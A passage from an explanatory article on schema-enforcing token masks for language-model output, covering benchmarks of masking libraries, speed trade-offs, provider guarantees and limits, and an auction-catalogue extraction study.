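| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 | 1 |

A rule that the program silently ignores is more dangerous than a rejected schema, which the developer learns about before the service goes live. For example, the version of XGrammar in this test didn't support limits on string length. If a schema capped a summary at 250 characters, the mask could let a longer one through without warning. Developers can catch such errors by running an ordinary schema validator on the finished object, which takes very little time.

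The tested versions of the programs date from late 2024, so current versions may enforce more. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and Guidance came first on most measures, so an independent test would be useful.

Geng and colleagues found that masking did not reduce Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality on three reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.1 percent without a mask to between 81.6 and 83.8 percent, depending on the masking program. Accuracy on a task that required joining the last letters of names rose from 50.7 percent to between 51.2 and 54.0 percent. The masks also limited the type of answer, which may account for some of the gain. The programs were supposed to enforce the same rules but scored differently, so details such as permitted spacing or token handling probably matter too.

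### Why measurements of speed disagree

Masking adds work because the program has to prepare each new schema, a step called compilation, and then compute a mask for every token. It can also save work through fast-forwarding, which means that when the schema fully determines a piece of text, the program writes it without running the model. Published measurements range from a large saving to an eightfold slowdown because they cover different parts of this process.

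| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | Time for a whole output with Guidance and without a mask | About half the time with Guidance |
| Chavan, September 2026 | Tokens per second with XGrammar and without a mask | 1.6 to 3.7% fewer on four of five models |
| Galeone and colleagues, May 2026 | Time per cloud call with a mask and with no system prompt | 3.6 to 8.2 times longer with a mask |

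The first result comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handling one request at a time on a single GPU. The figures are medians for function definitions.

| Program | Compilation | Time per token | Tokens written | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 15.4 ms | 65 | 1.08 s |
| Guidance | Under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms | 42 | 0.50 s |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms | 43 | 1.47 s |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms | 40 | 4.84 s |

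More than half of Guidance's time saving came from shorter outputs. At its normal speed, the unmasked model would have needed only about 0.74 seconds to write 42 tokens. Guidance also fast-forwarded about 16 of its 42 tokens. Fast-forwarding alone would reduce the average time per token to about 9.6 milliseconds, so the measured 6.4 milliseconds must partly reflect another difference in how the programs ran the model.

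The 50 percent saving therefore applies to one program and to objects with a lot of fixed text. With llama.cpp and Outlines, each token took about twice as long as without a mask. XGrammar ran separately on slower inference software, with no unmasked run for comparison, so the results don't show how much XGrammar itself slowed the model down.

Chavan made that comparison in the test of five small models described earlier. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. One model ran 8 percent faster with the mask, which Chavan attributes to variation between single runs. This variation is larger than the slowdowns on the other four models, so XGrammar's actual slowdown on these schemas may be close to zero.

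Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It then ran 9 to 13 percent slower on four of the five models. A 20-second compilation would matter to a service that builds a new schema for every request, but would be negligible if a million requests used the same schema.

The largest figure, from Galeone and colleagues, doesn't isolate the mask's effect on speed. Without a system prompt, the models solved the mathematics problems in ordinary prose, whereas the masked runs produced JSON, so any difference in output length counts towards the slowdown. When a rewritten prompt asked for JSON and no mask was active, the same models took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long as in the prose runs, so writing JSON was not slow in itself.

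The masked models may also have written a lot of filler, because their prompts didn't ask for JSON. OpenAI warns that without such an instruction, a model in its JSON mode may write blank space until it reaches the token limit. Something did go wrong with Gemma in the mask-only runs, where 52.4 percent of its outputs were exact duplicates.

### Faster masks from the parser's stack

Most masking programs have to check many tokens at every step, so their work grows with vocabulary size. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) moves this work to the compilation stage, using the fact that whether a token is permitted depends on what is on the parser's stack.

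Suppose the model has just finished a number inside nested lists. The token `]` needs at least one open bracket on the stack, and `]]` needs at least two. For these two tokens, stacks therefore fall into three classes, each with its own mask: no open brackets, one, or at least two. Li and colleagues prove that, for any token and any grammar their method covers, a finite-state automaton can read the stack and determine whether the token is permitted. They combine these automata into one that sorts all stacks into a finite number of classes. At each step, the program reads the stack once and looks up the mask stored for its class.

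The table compares their method with LLGuidance, the engine behind Guidance, using Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

| Grammar | LLGuidance, per mask | Parser-stack method, per mask | Compilation for the parser-stack method |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas | 72.7 µs | 2.3 µs | 28 seconds per schema |
| Java | 1,352 µs | 2.4 µs | 8 minutes |
| SQL | 826 µs | 2.6 µs | 78 minutes |

The JSON improvement makes little difference to a single request, because LLGuidance's 73 microseconds per mask is about 0.5 percent of the 15.4 milliseconds that the unmasked model took per token in Geng and colleagues' test. It matters more on a busy server. If one processor thread computes masks for 256 requests in turn, LLGuidance needs about 19 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 for the new method. Li and colleagues found that total output with their method came close to that of unmasked generation.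 The method's advantage over LLGuidance grew with the number of simultaneous requests and shrank with larger models.

The long compilation limits its use. The method saves 70 microseconds per token, so it makes up for 28 seconds of preparation only after about 400,000 tokens, or 10,000 calendar objects of 40 tokens each. Compiling the SQL grammar also took about 255 gigabytes of memory. However, a model's developer could compile a grammar once and share the result with every user.

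In the same tests, Li and colleagues measured an average of 26 milliseconds per mask for XGrammar on JSON schemas, which would more than double the time per token in Geng and colleagues' test. Chavan found that XGrammar adds almost no time, but used only 14 hand-written schemas. XGrammar's speed seems to depend heavily on the grammar, so developers should measure it on their own schemas.

### What providers guarantee

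By early 2026, the three largest providers all offered schema enforcement. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) described the API's outputs as guaranteed to follow the schema and announced support for more of JSON Schema. Anthropic began a public test in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

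The table compares the current rules in OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's guide.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, but a field can be null | Up to 24 per request |
| Extra fields not named in the schema | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Minimum and maximum numbers | Enforced | Not available |
| Length of lists | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Allowed | Not allowed |
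| Size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | Limits on the compiled grammar, 180 seconds to compile |
| Unsupported schema | Error | Error |

Both companies return an error for an unsupported schema instead of ignoring part of it. But Anthropic's software libraries can remove some unsupported rules before sending a schema, so developers may still need to check those rules themselves.

Google's documentation also says that responses will follow the supplied schema, but is less exact about the limits. In a forum post, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer quotes a warning that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas and complains that finding the threshold takes trial and error. According to Schema Gateway's *Gemini structured output guide*, Gemini can ignore schema features that it doesn't support. Schema Gateway offers a product that addresses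 this problem, so its description isn't independent. A developer can test the claim by asking for output that breaks a schema rule and checking whether the service blocks it.

OpenAI supports fewer output constraints for fine-tuned models, leaving out text patterns, number ranges and limits on the length of strings and lists. A team that has tuned a model for the content of its answers may therefore have to do more of the format checking itself.

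OpenAI also still offers JSON mode, an older feature that ensures valid JSON without enforcing a particular schema. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that most of the accuracy gain from masking comes from enforcing the schema. Llama-3.2-1B wrote exactly the right object in 55.6 percent of cases without a mask, 56.6 percent with a general JSON mask, and 68.7 percent with a mask for the specific schema.

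### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI's current guide lists support for text patterns, string formats, number ranges and limits on the length of lists. The company supported none of these when Geng and colleagues compiled their list. It would probably accept more of the benchmark's schemas today, although its ban on optional fields still excludes many of them in their original form. Simon Willison noted that ban, and another on extra fields, in *OpenAI structured outputs* when the feature launched.

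Compilation still causes delays. In 2024, OpenAI expected the first request with a new schema to typically take less than 10 extra seconds, and up to a minute for complex schemas. Its current guide describes the delay as limited to fine-tuned models in one passage and as affecting every new schema in another. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a schema used once a week has to be compiled each time. Amazon Web Services tells customers of its Bedrock service that a new schema can take about 90 seconds, and advises them to set timeouts of at least 120 seconds.

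### Refusals, cut-off outputs and other exceptions

The two main exceptions on OpenAI's 2024 list, refusals and cut-off outputs, still apply. If an OpenAI model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal appears in a separate field of the response. Anthropic marks a refusal with a special stop reason, but still returns the status code for a successful request and charges for the tokens. An application that checks only the status code would therefore try to read the refusal as data.

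Both companies report in the response when an output has reached its token limit, and Anthropic advises customers to retry with a higher limit.

OpenAI warns that a model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. A format therefore needs to allow a refusal or an empty answer, for example by letting a date field be null.

Anthropic also discloses that Claude may change the capitalisation of a permitted value, an exception many developers would not expect. For example, if the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3". The service reports no error, and a program that looks for an exact match would fail to recognise the value. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalisation when comparing such values.

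For tasks that only need a label, developers can avoid these problems with a classifier, a model that scores each permitted label and returns the highest-scoring one. It can't return anything else, but it usually needs labelled training examples and can still choose the wrong label.

### How enforcement changes the request

Turning on a provider's masking can also change the prompt. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that describes the expected format, so the no-harm theorem doesn't cover customers who enable the feature.

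Anthropic's API also puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If the explanation field is optional and the answer field is required, Claude has to write the answer before the explanation. Developers can avoid this by making both fields required.

Anthropic applies the mask only to Claude's final output, so the model can reason freely beforehand, as in the experiments on masking only the answer. The company advises against adding a field for step-by-step reasoning, which can trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

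Enforcement can also conflict with other features. Claude can't cite passages from supplied documents in the usual way while it writes JSON, because citations have to appear between parts of the text. Anthropic also stores compiled schemas separately from messages and without the same protections for health data, so a health service must not include patients' names in a schema's list of permitted values.

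### Reading auction catalogues

*Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) shows how these choices affect an actual application. It describes a system that turns scanned catalogue pages into JSON records with fields such as lot number, artist, title, date and dimensions. The system works with a collection of more than 15,500 auction catalogues, mostly from German-speaking countries between 1901 and 1945. Historians use them to trace the ownership of artworks, including works that the Nazis looted.

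The researchers tested models on 152 pages with 1,378 lots. They ran some of the models through commercial services, some through a publicly funded academic service, and some on their own graphics card. The local models were quantized, with weights stored at lower precision to save memory. The scores measure how closely the records matched the correct ones, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Schema only in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
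|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4-31B, academic service | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5-30B, academic service | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, local | No valid JSON | 0.72 |
| InternVL3-8B, local | No valid JSON | 0.61 |

Masking made little difference to the hosted models, but the local ones could not do the task without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the masked runs left the schema out of the prompt. The scores cover only lots whose numbers matched the correct records, so they exclude invented lots.

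Many catalogues use rows of dots to connect a description to a price, and Gemini models sometimes kept copying these dots until the request timed out. A schema normally permits any number of dots inside a text field, so an ordinary mask wouldn't stop this. Zinnen and colleagues solved the problem by telling the models in the prompt to ignore the dots.

Other errors concerned the meaning of the text. In the entry for a small Baroque chair, for example, "Baroque" could belong to the date, the title or the description, and a mask would permit all three. The researchers recommend that people check the extracted records, especially those from smaller models. They expect that fine-tuning on annotated auction records would significantly improve how models assign text to fields, but they decided against it because many museums and archives lack the staff to train and maintain their own model.
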